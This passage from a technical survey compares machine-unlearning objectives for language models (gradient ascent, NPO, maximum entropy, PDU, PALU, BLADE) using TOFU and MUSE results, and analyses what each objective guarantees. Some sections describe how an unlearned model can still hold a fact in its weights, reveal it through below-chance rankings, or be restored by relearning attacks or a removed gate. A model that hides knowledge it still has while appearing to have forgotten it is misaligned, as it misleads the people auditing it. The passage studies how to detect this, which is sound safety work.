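| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Much of the gap in utility between 0.49 and 0.24 comes from the use of a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The model unlearned by gradient ascent gave the neighbours' reference answers a probability of 0.06, against 0.21 for maximum entropy. Their scores for overlap with the wording of those answers were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.71. TriviaQA is better evidence of a real difference. Gradient ascent and NPO almost wiped out the model's ability to answer TriviaQA questions, which the researchers suggest is because those questions resemble the ones in the forget set. Maximum entropy lowered its score by about two and a half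 percentage points.

Maximum entropy's small advantage over gradient ascent in forget efficacy, 0.93 against 0.90, also comes from a single component, the truth ratio. Gradient ascent did at least as well on the other four, including word overlap and the probability of the answer. The truth ratio is the average probability of similar wrong answers divided by that of a paraphrased correct one. The score used here is best when the ratio is one, and a flat output tends to produce that ratio.

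The pattern was clearer on TOFU. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of the authors, its utility was 0.75 with maximum entropy, 0.55 with NPO, and zero with gradient ascent plus a retain term. Forget efficacy was 0.93 with maximum entropy and 0.69 with NPO. The researchers also removed the authors in successive batches of 10% until only a tenth remained, and maximum entropy still preserved most of the model's utility.

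Changing the retain term from ordinary training on the retain set to a KL penalty raised forget efficacy slightly but cut utility from 0.75 to 0.62 on the 5% task.

Such a model writes gibberish about the forgotten authors. Asked for memorable titles by one of them, the maximum-entropy model printed the same Cyrillic letter over and over. A nearly flat distribution still has a most probable token, and a program that always picks that token may get the same one each time. Sampling from a truly uniform distribution would instead produce a random mixture of tokens. The untrained model that served as the ideal similarly repeated the Portuguese word "depois".

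### Flattening the logits directly

The gradients of both KL losses become very small near the uniform distribution, and with a large vocabulary this happens before the logits are flat. For example, if 32,000 tokens all have the same logit except one that is higher by 1, that token's probability is only 0.00008, and both gradients on its logit are below 0.0001.

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, therefore wrote a loss in terms of the logits themselves. (They describe cross-entropy to a uniform target as entropy maximisation, so their criticism of "entropy-based" losses is aimed first at $\mathrm{KL}(U\|P)$.) At each token of the answer, they take the margin between the largest logit and the average logit, and square it:

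$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^2\right], \qquad m_t = \max_i z_{t,i} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} z_{t,i}$$

Here $T$ counts only the answer's tokens. The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal. Its gradient on the largest logit is about $2m$. In the example above, that is 2, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the gradients of the other two losses. This gradient also shrinks to zero at the uniform distribution, but only in proportion to the margin.

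For Aidan Li, the largest logit is 4.50 and the average is 1.85, so the margin is 2.65. Each training step lowers the logit of 1965 and raises the other three by equal amounts, so 1961 stays twice as likely as 1958. Once the logit of 1965 has fallen to that of 1961, training lowers whichever of the two is larger.

A small margin puts a ceiling on the probability of every token. Suppose that the largest logit is $\delta$ above the average. The other $K-1$ logits must then average $\delta/(K-1)$ below the overall average, so the largest is $\frac{K}{K-1}\delta$ above the average of the rest. Among all sets of logits with a given average, a set of equal ones has the smallest sum of exponentials. Putting that smallest sum into the softmax formula gives

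$$\max_i p_i \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\frac{K}{K-1}\delta}}$$

For Aidan Li, the bound is 0.92, and the actual probability is 0.90. With 32,000 tokens, a margin of 1 keeps every probability below about 0.00009, a margin of 5 keeps it below 0.005, and a margin of 10 allows up to 0.41. A model needs a margin of at least 12.6 to give any token a probability of 0.9. The bound is therefore useful only after training has removed most of the original margin.

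Entesari and colleagues also changed how training balances the forget loss against the retain loss. Gradient difference gives the retain loss a fixed weight, which has to suit the whole run. They instead let the developer set a limit on the retain loss, such as a certain percentage above its original value. The weight rises while the retain loss is over the limit and falls, though never below zero, while it is under. They call the whole method Primal-Dual Unlearning (PDU).

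### Forgetting at the price of fluency

Entesari and colleagues tested PDU on forgetting 10% of TOFU. They measured forget success by combining the answer's probability, overlap with its wording and the truth ratio. A language model also rated the responses' fluency from 0 to 10.

| Model | Version | Model utility | Forget success | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.19 | 9.7 |
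| | Retrained | 0.59 | 0.69 | 9.7 |
| | NPO | 0.48 | 0.67 | 9.0 |
| | PDU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before unlearning | 0.63 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| | Retrained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 9.8 |
| | NPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 9.4 |
| | PDU | 0.73 | 0.96 | 7.7 |

PDU had the highest forget success of any method on all four models tested. It also had the highest utility on the three Llama models, but on Gemma 7B its utility fell from 0.64 to 0.60. Its fluency was the lowest of any method on the two smaller Llama models, and on the 8B model only gradient difference scored lower.

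The researchers interpret the loss of fluency as a sign that unlearning worked. They argue that the model stopped making coherent predictions about the forgotten authors because it no longer had the knowledge, and they report that its fluency on other tasks was unaffected. Their table makes that explanation hard to accept, because the retrained models had never learned about those authors either and still scored 9.7 and 9.8. A model can evidently lack a fact and still write a normal sentence about it. In their conclusion, Entesari and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation, that the flattening was too strong. The loss covers every token of an answer, including ordinary words such as "the" and "was".

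PDU did less well on the news articles in MUSE. With Llama-2-7B, it reduced recall of the forgotten articles more than the other four methods did, but it also lowered the retain-set score the most, from 0.56 to 0.40. With the 13B model, it ranked in the middle.

### Flattening fewer tokens

If flattening ordinary words makes the output incoherent, one remedy is not to flatten them. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* does this with Prefix-Aware Localized Unlearning (PALU), which first uses another language model to mark the sensitive parts of each answer. For example, in a TOFU answer that gives an author's full name as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, only the name is sensitive.

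PALU then treats the tokens of the answer in three ways:

- On the first three tokens of each sensitive part, it flattens the logits.
- On the ordinary words, it applies a KL penalty that keeps the predictions close to the original model's.
- On the remaining sensitive tokens, it does nothing, on the theory that a model that has lost the start of the name won't reach the rest.

Sensitive tokens make up only about a quarter of TOFU's forget answers, so the KL penalty applies to most of the text. The theory about the rest of the name assumes that the model must produce the beginning itself. If a user supplies the first few tokens, the training has not directly targeted the tokens that follow.

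The method also limits the flattening to the $k$ tokens that the original model considered most likely at that position, a set $V_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in V_k} (z_i - c)^2$$

The researchers used $k$ = 5,000. For $c$, they tried several values and chose the average of all the model's current logits. A target of exactly uniform probabilities proved too strict, and they thought this was because it disturbed the natural pattern of the logits.

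PALU is therefore only partly a uniform-target objective. At its minimum, the top $k$ logits all equal the overall average. The other logits must then have that same average, so at least one of them is above it unless the whole output is flat. In the Aidan Li example with $k$ = 2, only the logits for 1965 and 1961 move. When both reach the average of the four logits, they have a probability of 0.23 each, 1994 has 0.13, and 1958 has 0.40. Fully minimizing PALU's objective would likewise make a token from outside the top 5,000 the most likely one. The fluency of PALU's answers suggests that training doesn't usually get that far.

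The paper compares PALU with seven other methods on forgetting 5% of TOFU. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares each unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a retrained model, and a value below 0.05 means the difference is statistically significant. Fluency is a gibberish classifier's score on answers about the forgotten authors. The table shows four of the methods and the retrained model.

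| Model | Version | Forget quality | Model utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Retrained | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| | Gradient difference | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| | NPO | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| | PDU | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | PALU | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrained | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| | Gradient difference | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| | NPO | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
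| | PDU | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| | PALU | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.87 |

PDU did badly on Llama-2-7B by all three measures. On the newer model, it passed the statistical test and its output was mostly readable, but its utility was well below the 0.73 that Entesari and colleagues reported for the same model on the 10% task. PALU kept nearly all of the original utility on both models, and its output was about as fluent as NPO's or slightly more so.

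The ranking by forget quality deserves less weight, because forget quality is a p-value and doesn't measure how similar two models are. The paper reports the rise from 0.63 to 0.71 on Llama-2-7B as a 13.4% relative improvement over the strongest rival, but both p-values mean only that the test found no significant difference.

The same caution applies to some of the experiments behind the design. Flattening only the single most likely token clearly destroyed the model's utility, and performance levelled off at about 5,000 tokens. Flattening three randomly chosen tokens gave a forget quality of 0.11, compared with 0.71 for the first three sensitive tokens and 0.63 for the whole answer, but none of these differs significantly from the retrained model. On Llama-2-13B, the whole answer scored higher than the first three sensitive tokens, at 0.58 to 0.50. The evidence supports the more modest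 claim that flattening a few well-chosen tokens works about as well as flattening the whole answer, while leaving the surrounding sentence intact.

### Stopping before uniform

A different way to limit the damage is to flatten every token but not completely. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clamp}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; \tau \log K - H(P_t)\big)$$

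with $\tau = 0.7$. Once the entropy at a position reaches 70% of its maximum, the loss there is zero and so is its gradient. Under plain maximum entropy, every position continues to pull on the shared weights until its distribution is exactly uniform. Pereyra and colleagues had tried a similar threshold in 2017 for the opposite purpose, to prevent overconfidence without slowing down learning. They found that it sped up training but added another setting to choose, and mostly did without it.

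The threshold applies to the entropy, not to the probability of any particular token. With four candidate years, it is 0.970. A distribution with 0.68 on 1965 and the rest split equally among the other three already meets it, so the loss could stop flattening the output while the model still answers correctly about two times out of three. With 32,000 tokens, the threshold corresponds to an even choice among about 1,400 of them, yet a single token could still have a probability of 0.36. In practice, training lowered the answers' probability much further. After BLADE, the average probability of the forgotten TOFU answers was between 0.002 and 0.015 on Llama 3.2 1B.

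BLADE combines this loss with several protections for the retain set. Before each forgetting step, it takes three steps of ordinary training on retained examples. Like PDU, it sets a limit on the retain loss, but it raises the weight on the retain term ten times as fast as it lowers it, so the weight stays high long after a violation. It also leaves the original model weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of the parameters in a 7B model.

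Toufikuzzaman and colleagues summarised their TOFU results with a harmonic mean of utility and two measures of forgetting. On Llama 3.2 1B, BLADE scored between 0.80 and 0.81 for all three sizes of forget set, while PDU scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80. On the 3B model, PDU was slightly ahead for the two larger sets. On MUSE, BLADE led by 0.82 to 0.60 for the Harry Potter books, and PDU led by 0.58 to 0.54 for the news articles. But PDU dropped to 0.005 when the researchers made the forget set four times as large, and to 0.02 after two unlearning requests in a row. BLADE stayed above 0.52 in both tests. The researchers acknowledge that BLADE remains open to relearning attacks.

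These results don't establish how readable BLADE's answers about forgotten facts are, because the judge checked those answers only for leaks and rated response quality only on retained questions.

The researchers also removed the parts of BLADE one at a time, using the Harry Potter books and a single random seed. The full method scored 0.823 in that run. Without the early stop, the score fell to 0.780, and knowledge of the retain set fell from 0.66 to 0.60. Two other protections mattered much more. Training all the weights instead of the adapters lowered the score to 0.459, and removing the limit on the retain loss lowered it to 0.233.

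When the same experiment replaced the clamped entropy with the logit-margin loss, the model scored zero on retained knowledge. In its original setting, that loss had produced the best TOFU results in Entesari and colleagues' comparison. PDU's own results have also varied between studies. On the Harry Potter books with Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.37 on retained knowledge in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests and 0.07 in those of *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*. A uniform target specifies what the model should output on the forget set after training, but how much damage training does depends heavily on the retain term, the learning rate and which weights can change.

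## What does each objective guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Suppose that training fully meets the objective on the forget set and causes no damage. What this guarantees is different for the outputs on the prompts used in training, the outputs on other prompts, and the weights. A guarantee about the weights covers all prompts, because the weights determine every output, but a guarantee about the outputs on the trained prompts doesn't extend to other prompts or to the weights.

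### How far the answer's loss can rise

If a vocabulary has $V$ tokens, a uniform output gives each of them a probability of $1/V$, and the loss on the correct one is

$$-\log \frac{1}{V} = \log V$$

For 32,000 tokens, this is 10.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. One bit, the base-2 unit, is 0.693 nats.) A uniform-target objective fixes the loss at this value. If the answer's probability fell further, the output would no longer be uniform, and training would push the probability back up.

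Loss-raising objectives keep lowering the answer's probability past the uniform point, where gradient ascent's push on the answer's logit, $1 - p_c$, is almost at its maximum of 1. NPO's push is weaker by then but still present. For a one-token answer that started at 0.90, with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight $W$ is still 0.53 when the probability reaches 1/32,000. Once the loss passes $\log V$, the true answer is less likely than it would be if tokens were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Even then, as the gradient-ascent path for Aidan Li showed, a low answer probability doesn't guarantee a high entropy.

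Real training runs don't reach the exact uniform point. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* reports that, after maximum-entropy training, the tokens in forgotten TOFU answers had an average probability between 0.004 and 0.016, depending on the size of the forget set. That is at least 130 times the uniform value of 0.00003, though a few tokens with high probabilities could account for much of the average. For gradient ascent with a KL retain term, the average was 0.0000 when forgetting 5% or 10% of the authors, which after rounding could be above or below the uniform value.

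### When the model always avoids the right answer

Pushing the answer's probability below that of every alternative also reveals the answer. Suppose an observer considers the four years equally likely for Aidan Li, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information. If unlearning always leaves the right answer with the lowest probability, an observer who can see the probabilities can recover all 2 bits by picking the least likely year.

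A single sampled answer reveals less. Let the model never answer 1965 and choose equally among the other three years. If it answers 1958, the observer can rule out 1958 and has three equally likely candidates left. The answer has revealed

$$2 - \log_2 3 \approx 0.42 \text{ bits}$$

But an observer who keeps asking will see all three wrong years after 5.5 answers on average, which leaves only 1965. If the output is exactly uniform, neither the probabilities nor any number of samples will reveal the right answer on this prompt, because the output would be the same whatever that answer was.

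Raising the loss does not always produce this leak. On the gradient-ascent path worked out earlier, 1994 has a probability of 0.008 when 1965 is down to 0.01, so an observer who picked the least likely year would be wrong. Further ascent would put 1965 last, because its logit keeps falling while that of 1994 levels off. Many unlearned models don't get that far. In 41 of the 42 cases that Yin and colleagues measured, the correct token was still too probable relative to its strongest rival. The observer also needs to know which tokens to compare, such as plausible birth years, because a full vocabulary contains thousands of irrelevant tokens with tiny probabilities.

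*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this risk in its definition of forgetting for models that process images as well as text. When the model chooses among fixed options, the right answer should not consistently rank first or be pushed into last place. The ranking should give no usable signal, even when the options are reordered.

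It isn't clear that the paper's own method meets this requirement. The method applies an NPO loss to the words that carry the answer and also trains the model to respond that it doesn't know. On the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, it cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people from 49% to 1.7%. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 10% even with ten. Either the model often failed to choose any of the options, or it systematically avoided the right one. The paper counts a lower score as better, so its results table can't distinguish between these explanations.

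An unusual output can also reveal which questions a developer wanted the model to forget. *LoTUS* (2025) repeats a warning about this "Streisand effect" in image classifiers. If a classifier confidently labels a cat as an airplane, the mistake makes the forgotten image more noticeable to an attacker. A uniform output has the same weakness. If a model answers questions about everyone else normally but gives a uniform output for Aidan Li, an observer can infer that somebody unlearned Li's record, though not what was in it.

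### Nearly uniform outputs

The probabilities are guaranteed to reveal nothing only if the output is exactly uniform. Suppose that unlearning leaves the three wrong years with equal logits and the right one, 1965, with a logit that is higher by 0.01. The probabilities are then 0.2519 for 1965 and 0.2494 for each of the others. The entropy is 1.386285, which is 99.999% of the maximum of 1.386294, but the right answer still ranks first. If unlearning leaves this small advantage on every question, an observer who sees the probabilities will be right every time, and so will a program that always prints the most probable of the four years.

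Someone who sees only random samples learns almost nothing, and the maximum-entropy loss puts a limit on how much. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X$ one sampled token, $K$ the number of possible tokens, and $P_Y$ the model's output when the answer is $Y$. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and it satisfies

$$I(Y;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) \le \log K - \mathbb{E}_Y[H(P_Y)] = \mathbb{E}_Y[\mathrm{KL}(P_Y\,\|\,U)]$$

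The inequality holds because no distribution over $K$ tokens has an entropy above $\log K$. On average over the possible answers, one sampled token therefore gives an observer no more information than the loss remaining after training. In the example, that loss is 0.000014 bits, and an observer would need about 700,000 samples to tell, with a gap of three standard deviations, that 1965 is more likely than one of the other years. So a low remaining loss protects against someone who can only sample, but not against someone who can rank the options.

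Some tests would also fail to detect the ranking. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) counts a fact as retained if the correct option ranks first and the entropy is below a threshold of up to 1 bit. Each question has five options, four answers and "Unknown". When the entropy is exactly 1 bit, a top-ranked correct answer can have any probability from 0.5 to about 0.83. A nearly uniform output over five options has an entropy of about 2.3 bits, so the test would not count the fact as retained even if the correct option ranked first every time.

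### Prompts outside the training set

Both objectives constrain the model's output only on the forget-set prompts. The effect of training may carry over to other wordings because the model processes them with the same weights, but neither loss requires this. A model could have a uniform output for "When was Aidan Li born?" and still pick him when asked which of several people was born in 1965.

The difference can be large. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to the 8B version of Qwen3-VL, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 62% to 5% on the forget set, but only from 61% to 40% on a separate test set that they also use to measure forgetting.

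In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 232 questions, each about one TOFU author to be forgotten and one to be kept. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 1B that had unlearned 1% of the authors, and scored how much the models' answers overlapped with the true answer about the forgotten author.

| Model | Overlap with the forgotten answer | Word-for-word leakage | Overlap with the retained answer |
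|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.374 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| Gradient difference | 0.336 | 0.125 | 0.241 |
| NPO | 0.310 | 0.128 | 0.165 |
| Retrained | 0.282 | 0.089 | 0.246 |

Both loss-raising methods leaked modestly more than the retrained model. NPO's overlap with the answers it was supposed to keep also fell by about a third. A mixed question is evidently similar enough to a forget-set question for unlearning to damage the retained half, but too different for it to remove the excess leakage from the other half.

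### What removal from the weights requires

For removal, as the first section explained, Deeb and Roger require zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. Let $Y$ again be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning (this $U$ is a procedure, not the uniform distribution). The criterion is then

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

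The criterion requires the unlearned weights and the answer to be statistically independent. Deeb and Roger limit it to questions that nobody could realistically answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A model that has never learned the date can still rule out most years in history, but it can't choose between those two. A question about a randomly generated birth year also qualifies.

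A model that meets the criterion can't reveal the answer $Y$ on any prompt. It computes every output from the prompt and its weights, and no computation can create information about $Y$ that its inputs don't contain. For the same reason, the model still can't reveal the answer after further training on data unrelated to it.

The implication doesn't run the other way. Imagine a model that recognises forget-set questions and changes only its last step. Let $h(x)$ be the features that its earlier layers compute from prompt $x$, let $M$ be the matrix that turns them into logits, and let $g(x)$ be 1 for a forget-set question and 0 otherwise. The unlearned model computes

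$$z = (1 - g(x))\, M h(x)$$

For Aidan Li's question, all the logits are zero, so the output is exactly uniform and the uniform-target loss is at its minimum. For retained questions, the output is the same as before. But $M$ and $h$ haven't changed, so anyone who sets $g$ to zero gets 1965 back with its original probability of 0.90.

A similar construction satisfies a loss-raising objective while leaving the answer in the weights. If the factor is $1 - 2g(x)$ instead, the logits for forget-set questions change sign, so the most likely answer becomes the least likely. The probability of 1965 falls from 0.90 to 0.007, and its loss rises to 4.9 nats.

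Deeb and Roger built a model that comes close to these thought experiments. They trained the first half of a language model's layers on the random birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 32%, although the layers that had learned them had not changed. Further training on other birthdays brought it back to 92%.

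Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, did something similar with an image classifier. They trained only the last layer, which took 6.2 seconds, to copy the original model's output with the forgotten class deleted. They then compared their model with five published unlearning methods on two output-based tests. Their model came closest to a retrained classifier on an attack that tries to tell whether an image was in the training data, and second closest on a measure of distance between outputs.

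Even training a model to copy the ideal outputs does not guarantee that an unwanted ability is removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to match, almost perfectly, the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted data. One started with the unwanted ability and the other started from random weights. The first relearned the ability much faster than the second learned it.

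Neither objective guarantees removal, but gradient ascent can also write a fact into a model that never had it, because it uses the right answer in training. Suppose a model never learned that Aidan Li was born in 1965 and gives each of the four years a probability of 0.25. Uniform-target training changes nothing, because its loss is already at its minimum. One step of gradient ascent of size 1 lowers the logit of 1965 by 0.75 and raises the others by 0.25, so the probability of 1965 falls to 0.11 and that of each other year rises to 0.30. The weights held no information about the year before this step, but now anyone can find it by looking for the lowest probability. The contrast is clearest for one-token answers. With longer answers, uniform-target training also uses the right answer, because the model takes its earlier words as context for the later ones.

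Nobody can calculate $I(U(\theta);Y)$ from one model and one fact, because they supply only one set of weights and one answer. Researchers therefore estimate it indirectly by trying to recover many independent facts. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures a different mutual information, between the model's internal representations and whether an example belonged to the forget set. A model could reveal that Aidan Li was in the forget set without carrying any information about Li's birth year.

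### What a retrained model would output

Retraining without the forget set removes a fact from the weights if no other data support it. The retrained model usually produces a plausible guess. It doesn't produce a uniform output or give the answer an unusually low probability.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* examined a Llama-2 model trained on only 90% of TOFU's authors. Asked about the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of the missing authors, the model said that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. In TOFU, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. GPT-4o classed 74% of the model's answers to the forget-set questions as hallucinations, meaning that they responded directly to the question and contradicted the reference answer, rather than admitting ignorance. The answers still had an average word overlap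 of 0.41 with the correct ones, probably in part because both repeat words from the question.

A retrained model can also give high probabilities to the tokens that carry the forgotten information. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) measured this for Llama 3.2 1B on three sizes of TOFU forget set. Before unlearning, these tokens had an average probability of about 0.95. In retrained models, the average was between 0.38 and 0.42, presumably because the question and the earlier words of the answer often make the next token easy to guess. A uniform output would give each token less than 0.00001. NPO left the average higher than in the retrained models, at 0.53 to 0.57. Gradient ascent left it higher for the largest forget set, at 0.58, and lower for the other two, at 0.31 and 0.34.

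A uniform target goes too far because it makes irrelevant tokens as likely as plausible answers. Asked for Aidan Li's birth year, a model retrained without data about Li would still answer with a year. If it spread its probability evenly over 100 plausible years, the loss on 1965 would be $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. Under a uniform output over 32,000 tokens, the loss is 10.4 nats, and 1965 is 320 times less likely than in the retrained model.

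The right target for recall is a retrained model's score, which can be above zero. On the news articles in MUSE, Cong and colleagues list a fact-recall score of 64 before unlearning and 32 for a retrained model. Gradient ascent scored 0 on both the news articles and the retain set. Yoon and colleagues conclude that neither lowering the likelihood of answers nor raising entropy guarantees in general that a model will behave like a retrained one.

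### When retained data still support the answer

The mismatch is largest when the retain set supports the fact as well. Cong and colleagues prove how large it must be. Let $A$ be the set of answers that an unlearning method penalises and $\alpha$ the most probability that it allows them in total. Let $\rho$ be the total probability that a retrained model gives them. If $\alpha < \rho$, then the output distributions of the retrained model, $p_R$, and the unlearned one, $\pi$, satisfy

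$$\mathrm{TV}(p_R, \pi) \ge \rho - \alpha$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_R\,\|\,\pi) \ge \rho \log\frac{\rho}{\alpha} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one set of answers. Choosing $A$ as that set gives the first bound. The second comes from grouping answers into those in $A$ and those outside it. Grouping answers can't increase the KL divergence, and the divergence between the two-group distributions grows as $\pi$ gives less probability to $A$.

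In the earlier case, the retain set includes the fact that Aidan Li turned thirty in 1995, so a retrained model might give 1965 a probability of 0.8. If the unlearned model gives 1965 a probability of 0.01, the total variation distance between the two models is at least 0.79 and the KL divergence is at least 3.2 nats, whatever probabilities the unlearned model gives the other years. A uniform output over the vocabulary gives 1965 a probability of 1/32,000, which raises the first bound only to 0.80 but the second to 7.8 nats. The bounds also apply when the retrained model's probability for 1965 is due to chance. If that probability is 0.25 and the unlearned model's is 0.01, the total variation distance is at least 0.24.

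If a method penalises only the exact answer to be forgotten, it doesn't limit the probability of other answers that reveal the same fact, as when the NPO model still answered "She mainly writes in English". If it penalises every answer that reveals the fact, it may also suppress answers that the retained data support. Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma. A developer could avoid this dilemma by setting $\alpha$ equal to $\rho$, but finding $\rho$ requires the retrained model that unlearning was meant to avoid.

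Their alternative is to estimate how much the forget set changed the log-probability of each answer and subtract that amount while the model generates text. They train two small assistant models to make the estimate. They prove that if the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every answer, ignoring any error common to all answers, each answer's probability is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of the retrained model's. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 1.22.

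This guarantee concerns the right target, but checking $\varepsilon$ requires a retrained model. On the mixed questions described above, the method's overlap with forgotten answers was 0.245, below the retrained model's 0.282. The method therefore appears to have overcorrected, although the paper counts the lower score as better. The method also leaves the original weights unchanged, so even a perfect correction would only hide the fact.

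### The guarantees side by side

The table assumes that a loss-raising objective has pushed the answer's probability as low as the developer wanted, and that a uniform-target objective has reached its minimum unless otherwise noted. The last column assumes that the forget set was the only source of the fact.

| Property | Loss-raising objective | Uniform-target objective | Retraining without the forget set |
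|---|---|---|---|
| Low answer probability on trained prompts | Yes, with no lower limit | Yes, exactly $1/V$ | No, the model may guess correctly |
| High entropy on trained prompts | No | Yes, the maximum | No |
| Visible probabilities don't reveal the answer | No, it may rank last | Yes if exactly uniform, no if nearly uniform | Yes |
| One sampled token reveals little about the answer | No, about 0.42 bits if the model always avoids one of four options | Yes, at most the remaining $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$ loss, even if nearly uniform | Yes, it reveals nothing |
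| The output doesn't show which questions someone unlearned | No | No | Yes |
| Protection extends to other prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Output matches a retrained model's | No | Only where the retrained output is itself uniform | Yes, apart from the randomness of training |
| Weights carry no information about the answer | No | No | Yes |

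## Which measurements of the output tell ignorance from avoidance?

Evaluators usually judge unlearning by asking the model questions, then scoring its answers or the probabilities it assigns to them. A model that doesn't know Aidan Li's birth year and a model that avoids giving it can both score well. To see which scores distinguish the two, suppose four models each answer 40 multiple-choice questions like the one about Li, the same number of questions as in TOFU's smallest forget set.

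- The knowing model gives the right year a probability of 0.90, and the wrong years 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.
- The avoiding model gives the right year 0.001 and each wrong year 0.333.
- The uniform model gives every year 0.25.
- The retrained model guesses. It gives the four years 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, in an order unrelated to the truth, so the right year gets each of these probabilities on ten of the 40 questions. For Li, it gives 0.40 to 1961, 0.30 to 1958, 0.20 to 1965 and 0.10 to 1994.

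The table shows averages over the 40 questions. For the ROUGE row, we assume that the uniform model, whose training flattened the output distribution at every word, prints gibberish and that the other models reply in full sentences.

| Measurement | Knows | Avoids | Uniform | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE overlap | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
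| Multiple-choice accuracy | 100% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Entropy | 0.415 | 1.105 | 1.386 | 1.280 |
| Truth ratio (TR) | 0.037 | 333 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 1 − min(TR, 1/TR) | 0.96 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.41 |
| max(0, 1 − TR) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Right answer's share, 1/(1 + TR) | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Forget quality (p-value) | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |

### Answer probability and word overlap

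Papers on unlearning usually count a lower answer probability as better. The avoiding model easily scores best by that standard, although anyone who can see its output probabilities can work out the answer. The answer probability is informative only when compared with the retrained model's 0.25.

With longer answers, the result also depends on how the evaluator averages over tokens. Maini and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the probability of the whole answer raised to the power of one over its length. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* uses the arithmetic mean. Suppose an answer has three ordinary tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and a year with a probability of 0.001. The geometric mean is 0.18 and the arithmetic mean is 0.74, both far above the probability of the year, which is the only token that carries the fact.

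ROUGE compares the model's text with a reference answer. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest series of reference words that appear in the same order in the model's answer and divides its length by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "Aidan Li was born in 1965", the wrong answer "Aidan Li was born in 1958" scores 5/6, or 0.83, while the right answer "1965" alone scores only 0.17. In the table, the avoiding and retrained models have almost the same overlap because both usually produce the reference sentence with the wrong year.

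Li, Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error in real models. The NPO model that still answered "She mainly writes in English" had a ROUGE score of just 0.20. The gradient-ascent model that repeated "always" got a perfect score of 0.00 on answer probability, ROUGE and their version of the truth ratio.

### Accuracy below chance

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can be compared with chance even when there is no retrained model to compare against. If the facts are random and each question has four options, an ignorant model should get about 25% right. Accuracy well below that is a warning sign, because a model can't reliably miss the right answer without some information about what it is.

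The more questions a test has, the less far below chance a score must fall to suggest avoidance. On a test of 40 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random would get every question wrong about once in 100,000 tests. It would get five or fewer right in 4% of tests and seven or fewer right in 18%, so an accuracy of 17.5% (seven right) is weak evidence that the model is avoiding answers it knows.

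Accuracy at chance doesn't prove ignorance either. On a test of 40 four-option questions, a model that still answers ten correctly and avoids the right option on the other 30 also scores 25%. Its rankings of the options would reveal the avoidance, since the right option would come first ten times and last 30 times. In an ignorant model, the right option should take each of the four places about ten times.

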